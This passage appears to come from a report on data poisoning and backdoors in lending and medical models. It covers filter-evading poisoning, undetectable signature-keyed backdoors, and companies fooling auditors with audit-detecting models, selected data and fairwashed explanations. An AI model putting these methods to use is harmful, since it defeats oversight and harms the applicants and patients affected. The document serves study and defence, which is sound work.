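The attacker can also design the poison to get past the filter. If the filter's threshold depends on an average of the suspect data, adding records shifts both the average and the threshold. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) presents three attacks that get past filters based on averages, training loss and nearest neighbours. One method is to cluster the poisoned records in a few places, so that each has others close by.

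Other filters, such as TRIM, delete the records that the model fits worst. In their 2018 work on regression, Jagielski and colleagues found that TRIM kept the model's error within 1% of the unpoisoned level. Its results on small groups, described earlier, were uneven even though Jagielski and colleagues gave it the exact number of poisoned records. SEVER, which looks for records with unusual effects on the parameters, was also erratic. In one cluster of face photographs it reduced the rise in error from 48 points to 17, but in another the rise went from 12 points to 13.

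### Looking inside the network

Poisoned records that look normal in the raw data may stand out in the internal representations of a network trained on them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find backdoor examples. The owner trains a network on the suspect data and collects its internal representations of all the examples with a given label. He subtracts their average, finds the direction in which they vary most, and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. He then deletes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the maximum number he expects to be poisoned, and retrains.

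The method works because the network amplifies the trigger as a strong clue to the label, which pushes the poisoned examples away from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that this scoring separates the two sets if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of examples with that label that are poisoned and σ² is the largest variance of either set in any direction. The averages must therefore be about 11 standard deviations apart for ε = 5%, and about 24 for 1%. Detection may succeed at smaller distances, but the guarantee requires a larger distance when a smaller share of the examples is poisoned.

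Without a trigger, poisoned records don't stand out from the group they imitate. The direction of greatest variation may then be the one that separates the minority from everyone else, in which case the owner deletes genuine minority records. When Jagielski and colleagues tried spectral signatures on a poisoned cluster of faces, the method deleted 15% of the training set but found only 45% of the poison. The attack then raised the cluster's error rate by 29 percentage points, compared with 22 without the defence.

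*Activation clustering* starts from the same representations. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) compress each example's representation to a few numbers, then split the examples under each label into two clusters. In their tests, more than 99% of the poisoned examples fell into a different cluster from the clean ones. Clean data tended to split roughly in half, so a cluster much smaller than the other is suspicious. To check it, the owner can train a new model without that cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If the new model mostly gives them another label, they are probably poisoned.

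Chen and colleagues report that the method still works when a label covers several kinds of example. However, a genuine minority can also form the smaller cluster, and a model trained without it may misclassify its members. On face images, the method found all the poison but discarded a quarter of the training set. On film reviews, it found 45% of the poison and discarded 31% of the data.

### Comparing labels with those of similar records

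A nearest-neighbour check compares each record with perhaps the 20 most similar ones. If more than half have a different label, the owner deletes the record. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested such checks against FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes training labels but not the images. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, made a network misclassify 99.7% of images from the chosen class that contained the attacker's trigger.

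The check's accuracy depends on which network's representations are used to measure similarity. Dey and Islam tested it on an attack that relabelled dogs as cats. With the poisoned network's representations, the check had an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than guessing, because training on the false labels had moved the representations of the mislabelled dogs closer to those of cats. With representations from DINOv2, a public image network that had not been trained on the false labels, the AUROC rose to 0.967.

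They also measured how much data each defence deletes. SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, cut the attack's success rate to about 1% but deleted 20% of every class. Filtering images by comparing them with the class averages in DINOv2's representation deleted 6%, and the retrained model was more accurate and harder to attack. But this was the easiest case, and in three others about a quarter of the attack survived. An attacker who knew about this check also evaded it before evading the alternatives. A better detection score did not guarantee a safer model. In the dog attack, the Confident Learning method had the higher AUROC but left the attack 2.6 times as successful.

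All these tests favoured the defender because correct labels outnumbered false ones. About 1,400 of the 5,000 dogs had false labels, so most of a mislabelled dog's neighbours still had the right label. In Jagielski and colleagues' attack with two poisoned records for each genuine one, a genuine record's neighbours mostly carry the false label, so the check would delete the genuine records and keep the poisoned ones.

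### Repairing the model, or tracing its mistakes

Owners who download a finished model have no training data to filter. They can instead prune the model by removing neurons that clean inputs hardly activate, stopping when accuracy on a trusted dataset falls to a chosen limit, and then fine-tune the rest on trusted data. Pruning relies on the harmful behaviour having its own neurons, which may be true of a backdoor because clean inputs contain no trigger. Label flipping without a trigger changes how the network handles a group's ordinary inputs, so the neurons involved are active on clean data and are not removed. If the trusted dataset contains few members of a group, the neurons that the group depends on may also be rarely activated, and the owner may remove them by mistake.

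*Influence estimates* start from a known mistake, such as the refusal of a borrower who later proved creditworthy, and work back to the training records that contributed to it. The method reuses the calculation behind the attack by Solans and colleagues. For n training records,

effect of record i on the loss for this borrower ≈ −(1/n) gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ,

where g is the slope of the borrower's loss with respect to the parameters, gᵢ is the same slope for record i, and H measures how steeply the training loss curves around its minimum. A positive result means that the record made the mistake worse. The investigator ranks all the records by this number and examines those at the top.

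A real default by a similar borrower has the same effect as a forged one, so the ranking can't separate them. Genuine records from small groups also tend to rank high. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation to show that a record's effect on predictions for its own group grows roughly in inverse proportion to the group's size. The calculation is also slow. Jagielski and colleagues used it to design attacks, which took 5.4 hours on average even when they trained only a network's last layer. They also cite evidence that the method is unreliable on deep networks. Tran and colleagues add that it doesn't directly apply to backdoors, because these cause no mistakes on ordinary cases to trace.

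The most extensive recent comparison suggests that few of these defences are ready for use. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Only about 58% of the papers consider an attacker who adapts to the defence, and more than 73% test on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. In the experiments, spectral signatures often preserved the model's accuracy but left the backdoor working. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs, only a data filter called Metasift stopped the attacks without ruining the model. These papers usually report overall accuracy, attack success and detection rates, none of which would reveal harm to one group.

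### What filtering costs the smallest group

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured that harm for EPIc, a filter that *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) introduced as fast and effective. During training, EPIc repeatedly deletes examples whose effect on the model's parameters is unlike that of any other example. EPIc removed nearly all the poison, but it also deleted the smallest group's examples at a similar rate.

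To measure the harm from those deletions, the researchers compared the ordinary filter with a version that could not delete minority examples. On CelebA, where the smallest group is blond men, accuracy for the worst-off group was 54.8% with the protected version and 40.5% with the ordinary filter. Overall accuracy was 94% in both cases, and the backdoor almost never worked in either. An owner who checked only those two figures would miss the harm to the worst-off group. On the bird photographs, the worst-off group lost 3 to 7 points, but results varied so much between the three runs that these smaller losses may be partly chance.

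Combining the filter with a method that gives extra weight to neglected examples did not solve the problem. A strict filter left too few minority examples to amplify, while a lenient one left poisoned examples, which the method also amplified.

### What privacy noise costs

*Differential privacy* guarantees that adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the trained model. It also limits the effect of a few poisoned records, though the guarantee weakens exponentially as their number grows. At each small step, the usual training method calculates how each record would change the parameters (its gradient), clips any gradient longer than a set limit, sums the gradients and adds random noise.

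Both the clipping and the noise tend to hurt small groups more. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) explains that members of a minority often have longer gradients because the model fits them badly. If a minority makes up 10% of the data and its gradients are four times as long as the majority's, it has 31% of the total influence on the parameters. Clipping every gradient to the majority's length cuts that share to 10%. The noise is equally strong for everyone, but Suleymanov and colleagues estimate that the useful signal about a group grows with the square root of its size, so a group of 100 would have a tenth of the signal of a group of 10,000.

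Private training can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) showed that it reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports a gap of about 12% in those experiments. In an experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 points for the well-represented classes and 68 points for the under-represented one. On two census datasets in the same paper, however, the minority did not always lose more accuracy. In 2026, Suleymanov and colleagues tested ten versions of six real datasets and found that some groups kept acceptable accuracy while others, often the under-represented ones, fell to near-random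 accuracy.

Clipping less harshly reduces the damage. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum clipping limit and reports significantly better accuracy for the worst-served class. But the records that the model fits badly include poisoned ones, so a higher limit also gives an attacker more influence.

### Training for fairness and robustness together

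If rare genuine records and poisoned ones look alike, the owner needs outside evidence to distinguish them. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses a small trusted dataset for this. It trains a classifier against two other models. One learns to predict a person's group from the classifier's decision, and the other learns to distinguish training records, paired with the classifier's predictions, from trusted records with their correct labels. The classifier learns to predict accurately while making both models fail, so its decisions reveal little about group and its predictions follow the pattern of the trusted labels. The method also uses the second model's outputs to give less weight to training records that look poisoned.

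Roh and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training data, all from one sex, choosing the flips that reduced accuracy most. The trusted set was 5% of the size of the training data. The table shows the disparate impact ratio and the accuracy before and after poisoning.

| Training method | COMPAS, ratio | COMPAS, accuracy | Adult, ratio | Adult, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR-Train | 0.84 → 0.85 | 67.6% → 67.0% | 0.83 → 0.85 | 82.4% → 80.9% |
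| Adversarial debiasing (fairness only) | 0.85 → 0.81 | 68.0% → 57.0% | 0.85 → 0.76 | 76.7% → 56.3% |
| Label bias correction (fairness only) | 0.87 → 0.84 | 67.1% → 67.1% | 0.83 → 0.76 | 82.5% → 79.2% |
| Logistic regression | 0.47 → 0.45 | 67.4% → 63.1% | 0.33 → 0.19 | 84.7% → 81.9% |

FR-Train was clearly best on Adult. On COMPAS, label bias correction did about as well without any trusted data, and FR-Train's average over ten runs was slightly worse. The attack targeted accuracy, so the table doesn't show how well FR-Train would work against poison designed to widen the gap.

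The trusted labels were also only guesses. Roh and colleagues paid online workers 3 cents an answer to guess, from a person's recorded features, whether that person would reoffend or earned over $50,000. They averaged up to 11 answers for each person. The workers were about as accurate as a logistic regression model, but any prejudice they shared would enter the trusted set. When true outcomes replaced the workers' guesses, the ratio on COMPAS rose from 0.85 to 0.90.

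A trusted set drawn at random has few members of small groups, like the expert-labelled test sets described earlier. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest building a set with equal numbers from each group, but warn that it may be hard to collect enough minority examples and keep them free of poison.

A later method, from *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022), looks for outliers separately within each combination of group and label. Women who repaid are compared only with other women who repaid, so they are no longer flagged for being unlike the majority. The method tries deleting the suspicious records from one combination at a time, retrains the model, and uses a clean validation set to find the combination with the most poison. It still requires data on each person's group, and within each group it could wrongly flag the records of rarer kinds of people as poison.

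### Splitting the data among models that vote

Some defences come with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a decision. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published such a defence in 2020. It divides the training records into many shares and trains a separate model on each, and the models then vote on each new case. A fixed rule that ignores the label, such as one based on the customer number, assigns each record to a share, so changing one label can affect only one model.

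For example, a lender might have 10,000 records and 101 models, of which 80 vote to approve an applicant and 21 vote to refuse. In the worst case, each poisoned record turns one approval into a refusal. After 29 such changes the vote is 51 to 50 and the lender still approves, so the decision is certified against any 29 poisoned records. In general, a decision is safe against r poisoned records if the winning side leads by more than 2r votes.

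The guarantee is weaker for a small group. Each model trains on about 99 records, so a group that makes up 1% of the data supplies one record per model on average, and about 37% of the models get none. The models' votes on members of that group will often be close, and a vote of 53 to 48 is safe against only two poisoned records. If the group's decisions are safe against two and everyone else's against 29, the average certificate is still 28.7. A lender that published only the average would hide the group's weaker protection.

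A certificate also guarantees only that a decision will stay the same. If 70 models wrongly refuse a creditworthy minority applicant because their training data included nobody like her, the certificate guarantees the wrong refusal. With 11 models, each would train on about nine of the group's records, but no decision could then be certified against more than five poisoned records. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* counts such voting among the robust training methods that often make models considerably less accurate.

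### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Certificates of this kind assume that the owner trains the models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays another company to train its loan model. The bank checks the model's accuracy on its own data and finds nothing wrong. The company then sells a service that tells applicants which digits of their application to change, such as the last few of the loan amount, to guarantee approval.

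The company hides this mechanism with a *digital signature scheme*, which lets a computer check that a message came from its stated sender. Someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but forging one from the public key alone is infeasible. The company builds this check into the loan model, which treats the main digits of every application as a message and the minor ones as a possible signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for almost every ordinary application, the model decides normally. If it is valid, the backdoor overrides the normal decision. To use the backdoor, the company signs the main digits and writes the signature into the minor ones.

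Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure without the secret key can find even one application on which the original and backdoored models disagree. The proof assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes the same. Every test on clean data, including a comparison of error rates between groups, would therefore give the same result for both models. Seeing signed applications doesn't help an outsider make new ones either. The example concerns illicit approvals, but the mechanism can reverse any decision, so software that prepared the applications could sign those from one group to have them refused.

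This result covers tests of inputs and outputs. A person who read the network's code might notice the signature check, since the construction does not disguise it. A signature may also not fit in a short loan form, which has far less space than an image. Twenty numerical fields with two spare digits each can hold about 133 bits in total, while ordinary signatures take several hundred.

Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate result for inspectors who can see everything, including the parameters and the training data. In this case, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features, but not the deep networks in common use. It needs stronger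 assumptions about how hard it is to solve certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points) and to find hidden patterns in random data. The backdoor is also easier to steal, because the same change activates it on every input.

Fine-tuning may not remove the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but further training by the usual method doesn't change it.

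### Removing what nobody can detect

A model's owner can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. If the trigger is in the last two digits of the loan amount, rounding every amount to the nearest hundred removes it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a more general defence, in which the owner makes several copies of each input, adds random noise to each copy and averages the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model worse for everyone.

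*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and different co-authors, relies on the structure of the true answers instead. In the simplest case, the true answer is a weighted sum of the input fields. For an applicant x, the owner picks a random input r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Neither input contains the applicant's original digits, so a trigger hidden in them has no effect. Repeating this with different random inputs protects against occasional wrong answers. The guarantee holds only if the true answers at least approximately follow a simple mathematical form, and nobody has shown that loan repayment or disease does.

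Another approach is to detect the trigger when an input containing it reaches the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that, for decision trees of limited size, detection can be faster than learning a new model from scratch. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which isn't true of real loan applications.

The bank could also demand proof that the supplier trained the model as agreed. Cryptographic methods for this exist, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The bank would also have to provide or verify the random numbers used in training, because one attack tampers only with those. And a bank that hired the supplier for its expertise may not know what training procedure to ask for.

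### Keeping the data trustworthy

Prevention avoids having to guess which unusual records are false. A *provenance record* lists where each training record came from, who entered or changed it, and when. An investigator can then search for edits by one employee or deliveries from one supplier, rather than for unusual people. In the earlier example, where an insider changed 100 repayments in one district to defaults, the provenance record would show a burst of edits that all made the same change.

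Digital signatures can be used to hide a backdoor, but they can also protect a dataset. The owner calculates a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters a single entry, and signs the fingerprint. Before each retraining, the data team checks the file against the signed fingerprint. This reveals any change made after signing, but not a false label that was already in the file.

Separation of duties makes such false labels harder to enter. The person who records payments should not also be able to edit the training file, hold the signing key or approve the new model. An attacker then needs an accomplice or a second stolen password. Without this rule, an insider might be able to change the data and then alter the log to remove the evidence.

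*Double labelling* means having a second person determine the outcome independently, from the original bank statement or scan. It is expensive, so it matters which records are checked. In the district example, the training file held 12,000 loans and 180 recorded defaults from the district, 100 of them false. Checking 20 loans chosen at random from the whole file would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one false default. Checking 20 of the district's recorded defaults would find about 11 false ones. Unlike an outlier filter, this check corrects the false records and keeps the genuine ones. The lender pays for the staff time.

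A second label helps little if both labellers rely on the same corrupted source or share the same prejudice. It also can't expose an attacker who only withholds records, since everything left in the file is true. The owner has to count the records from each group when they arrive and compare that number with the number that reach training to detect this.

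## What do regulators require, and what should an audit check?

Most laws and official guidance treat discrimination and security as separate subjects. A lender or hospital can usually satisfy both sets of rules without measuring how an attack would change its model's treatment of each group. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to connecting the two subjects. It warns that attackers may try to make a medical device biased, but doesn't prescribe a test for this.

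### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. They also include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body.

Article 10 requires the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, to document where its data came from, examine the data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, and act on any it finds. The data must be representative enough of the people the system will be used on and, as far as possible, free of errors. This amounts to a duty to test for unfairness, but the Act does not specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups.

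The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with ready-made components used in training. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs shape its later inputs. This could apply to a lender whose refusals leave a whole district out of its next training data.

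The same article's rules on attacks first refer to "unauthorised third parties". An employee who edits loan records as part of his job is not a third party and may be fully authorised. The later clause on data poisoning has no such limit, so a careful provider would also plan for attacks by insiders.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs, although either can cause the same unwanted change in a model's output.

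No article of the EU AI Act explicitly requires a provider to test fairness under attack. The Act arguably implies this, because providers must manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and document possible discriminatory effects. Technical standards could settle the point, but the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

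The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A credit model released in November 2027 could be exempt for years if routine retraining doesn't count as a significant design change.

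The Omnibus also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. One condition is that the manufacturer demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires, so manufacturers who take this route should still have to consider poisoning.

Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own systems before release, with no outside body involved. National financial supervisors then oversee the systems that banks use. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office new powers to enter premises, copy records and order companies to preserve data, but these powers don't cover medical devices or the bank systems those supervisors oversee.

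### Medical devices in Europe

Device makers lobbied to keep their products out of the AI Act's direct reach. An annex to the Act lists the product laws it works with in two sections. Products under the laws in Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Products under those in Section B are exempt from almost all of the Act, including Articles 10 and 15.

During the negotiations over the Omnibus, members of the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that the devices would keep the "high-risk" label but no longer carry any meaningful duties. Member state governments also resisted the move, and in the final text only machinery moved to Section B. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that certify devices, confirms that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices.

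Medical devices may not stay in Section A. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate European Commission proposal of December 2025 to move them to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law. The Commission could restore particular requirements later. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has largely kept the original proposal, and MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, now treats the reform as its main chance to end what it sees as duplicate rules. Even if devices stay in Section A, the Commission has until August 2027 to identify duties it can relax because device law already gives equal protection.

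### Lending in the United States

US lenders have recently lost one of their main reasons to test for unequal results. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. Until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Act, also recognised claims of *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. These claims required no proof that the lender meant to discriminate. The law never required statistical tests, but lenders ran them to avoid such claims.

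On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer group NCLC, argues that the rule severely weakens the bureau's enforcement of fair lending.

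Greenberg Traurig points out in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first challenge in Washington in May (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The alliance's co-plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, which sell fair-lending analysis and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. Civil rights and community groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

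The change matters for poisoning because the lender that is attacked is also the one that rejects applicants. Suppose an insider poisons a lender's model and it starts rejecting creditworthy women. The lender didn't intend this, so intentional discrimination would be hard to prove. A disparate impact claim would not have required proof of intent. If the lender found the problem and kept using the model, that might be evidence of intent, so a cynical lender has a reason not to check its model for discrimination.

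Other laws still apply to unintended discrimination. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations, including that its automated underwriting produced unfair results. New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. In 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that focuses on notices, explanations and human review.

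In 2011, bank supervisors issued guidance telling banks to have their models reviewed by qualified people who hadn't built them. These reviewers were to challenge each model, check its data and compare its predictions with what happened. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced this with shorter, non-binding guidance aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Independent validation could expose poisoned data, but a validator who looks only at overall losses would miss the district attack described earlier, because the lender's default rate fell slightly.

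### The FDA, NIST and the United Kingdom

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. It recommends that manufacturers report performance separately by characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity. Its cybersecurity section lists data poisoning and warns that attackers may manipulate training data to create or worsen bias, or plant backdoors that trigger biased behaviour. The guidance isn't binding, and it lets manufacturers choose which tests to use.

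US law has firmer requirements for ordinary cybersecurity. Since 2023, makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of each device's software components. The list can help trace a tampered library, but it wouldn't reveal a false diagnosis in the training data.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks gives companies a shared vocabulary, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. NIST's framework for managing AI risk lists security and fairness as separate qualities of a trustworthy system and leaves users to connect them.

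Britain still holds lenders liable for unintended discrimination, which the CFPB no longer does. Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender may be liable for *indirect discrimination* if a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and the lender can't show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The financial regulator also expects firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results. Neither rule mentions poisoning, but a firm that follows them has to look for the harm that poisoning would cause.

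| Rules | Test for fairness | Test for security | Test of fairness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Measures against poisoning required where appropriate | Not explicit |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Not required | Not covered | Not covered |
| US bank guidance on models | Not specified | Independent validation, but no poisoning test | Not covered |
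| FDA law and guidance | Recommended | Required for connected devices | Warns of the risk but sets no test |
| NIST taxonomy | Not covered | Describes attacks and defences | Sets no test |
| UK equality and finance rules | Firms must monitor results | Covered by other rules | Not covered |

### A model that recognises its examiner

Any of these rules can lead to an audit, and a dishonest company can prepare for one. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. A lender's software could similarly recognise audit applications if they arrive in a single batch, come from a known account or describe people who don't exist. It could then send them to a fair model and real applications to a biased one.

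The company could also change the model after the audit. Suppose an auditor submits 2,000 test applications, and the company later switches to a model that gives the same answers to those 2,000. How much the new model can differ on other applications depends on the kinds of model the company might use.

Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above a certain income, though the cut-off may differ for men and women. For each sex, she can test an income in the middle of the possible range, see whether the applicant is approved, and halve the range each time. Ten queries narrow a range about a thousandfold, so 20 are enough to locate both cut-offs closely. Any later model of the same kind that gives the same answers must treat men and women almost exactly as before.

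A large neural network can give almost any combination of answers, so the company could keep all 2,000 audited answers the same and still refuse every woman outside the audit. In 2022, Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang studied how to choose queries that prevent this manipulation. In 2024, Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved that if the company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling for estimating measures such as the demographic parity gap. An auditor of such a model has to keep sampling real decisions after approval, because the audited answers don't constrain the model's other answers.

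### Data chosen to look fair

When auditors work from a company's past decisions, the company may choose which ones to hand over. After the attack, the model used by the lender in the first section approves 60% of 9,000 majority applicants and 40% of 1,000 minority applicants. Suppose an auditor asks for 2,000 records. The lender supplies 1,800 majority records with the true approval rate and 200 minority records chosen so that 108 are approvals, which makes the minority approval rate look like 54%.

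| | All decisions | Records given to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approval rate | 60% | 60% |
| Minority approval rate | 40% | 54% |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Overall approval rate | 58.0% | 59.4% |

Every record is genuine and the groups appear in the right proportions. Even if the auditor knows the lender's true overall approval rate, the difference of 1.4 points won't look suspicious, because a random sample of this size would often be off by as much. If she had drawn the 200 minority records at random herself, the chance of finding 108 approvals would have been less than one in 100,000.

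In 2020 Kazuto Fukuchi, Satoshi Hara and Takanori Maehara showed how a company could automate this selection. Their method finds a subset that meets a fairness target while staying as close as possible to the distribution of the full data, which makes it hard to distinguish statistically from a random sample. An auditor can guard against this by drawing the sample from a complete log and checking the log's totals against something the company can't easily alter, such as the number of loans in its published accounts.

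### Explanations that mislead

Regulators often ask for explanations because few people can read a neural network directly. US lenders, for example, must give refused applicants specific reasons. But a company can produce a plausible but false explanation. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called this *fairwashing* in 2019 and showed how to do it systematically. A company searches for a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that agrees with most of the real model's decisions but treats groups more equally. It then presents the simple model as a summary of the real one.

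The lender's attacked model shows how little disagreement this takes. Suppose a short list of rules reproduces the decisions the model made before the attack. The rules disagree with the attacked model only on the 140 minority applicants who were rejected because of the attack, so the two agree on 98.6% of all applicants. An auditor might accept the rules as a faithful summary of the attacked model, and would then calculate a disparate impact ratio of 0.90 when the model's actual ratio is 0.67. Among minority applicants the two agree on only 86%, so checking agreement separately for each group would expose the deception.

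Other explanation methods, such as the widely used LIME and SHAP, explain one decision at a time. They alter an applicant's details in many small ways and measure which changes affect the answer. Many of the altered records are unrealistic, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that exploited this. It learned to distinguish altered records from real ones, discriminated by race or gender on the real ones, and used a harmless feature on the rest. The explanations tended to attribute its decisions to the harmless feature. This worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

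A refused applicant has even less information. In 2020, Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compared her position to that of a guest turned away from a nightclub by a bouncer who blames the guest's shoes when the real reason is something else. She can't disprove the lender's explanation alone, but two applicants might be able to together, if the lender said it refused one for low income but approved the other, who earned less and had otherwise similar details. An auditor with many explanations can search for such contradictions, though a lender that lies carefully could avoid most of them.

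### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can estimate approval and error rates for each group if the inputs resemble real cases and the model behaves normally, but she learns much less about rare behaviour. If a trigger appeared by chance in one of every 100,000 inputs, 10,000 random queries would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

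An auditor with access to the model's parameters and code can calculate a fingerprint of the model, check months later that the company is still using the same one, and examine the model's internal representations. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires the model's internals and information about how the company built it, as well as query access. Even with access to the parameters, though, the detectors that Xue and colleagues tested performed only slightly better than guessing on group-specific backdoors.

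An auditor needs the training data, not only the model, to check whether the labels are true. The auditor can compare them with bank statements or have radiologists reread the scans. Logs show who changed a label and when. The auditor can also use the logs for a *replay test*, which means running past applications through the audited model and comparing its outputs with the decisions customers actually received.

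A replay test can work with a small sample if the auditor samples by group. Suppose the lender shows the auditor its clean model but uses the attacked one for customers, so that 140 of the 1,000 minority applicants get a different answer. A random sample of 300 from all 10,000 decisions would have a 98.5% chance of including at least one mismatch. Sampling just 30 minority decisions would raise that chance to 99%.

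| Access | What the auditor can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Group error rates on her own test cases | Rare triggers, or different treatment of real applicants |
| Parameters and code | Whether the model in use is the audited one, and how it represents groups | False labels in the training data |
| Training and test data | Whether labels match original records, and how many records each group has | Records that someone removed before the file reached her |
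| Logs of edits and decisions | Who changed what, and whether past decisions match the audited model | Changes by anyone who can also alter the logs |

Under the AI Act, public authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess the system and have exhausted other ways of checking it or found them insufficient. Private auditors get only the access that the company agrees to in the contract.

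### What a mandatory audit could include

Abtahi and colleagues, among others, want compulsory testing against attacks. To protect groups, this testing would have to combine tests that most rules now describe separately. One way is a poisoning drill. The owner copies the training data, corrupts a small, recorded share of one group's labels in the copy, and uses it to train a test model that is never used on customers or patients. The owner then measures how far that group's error rate rises and whether the usual checks detect the corruption. The results would show which groups need the closest protection, but only against the kinds of poisoning tested.

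The audit would also need a test set from a source the company doesn't control. A regulator or a group of hospitals could keep one and run submitted models on it without releasing the records. If companies could study the test set, they might tune their models to it, and an attacker could learn how to avoid detection. But a shared set goes out of date, and its patients may be quite different from those at a given hospital, so models would still need local testing.

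Requiring provenance records would take less new legislation, because the AI Act will already require providers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from and how the data were labelled. An auditor could ask for these documents, along with the number of records for each group and a list of changes to the labels.

Updates are harder to regulate because many companies retrain often. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year, which leaves up to a year between a poisoned update and the next test. The AI Act requires providers to reassess a system after a substantial modification, but not after changes they planned and assessed in advance. The FDA similarly lets manufacturers agree on a plan with the agency for future updates and then make them without a new application each time. If the plan covers retraining on new data, poisoned data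 could enter through an update that nobody outside the company reviews.

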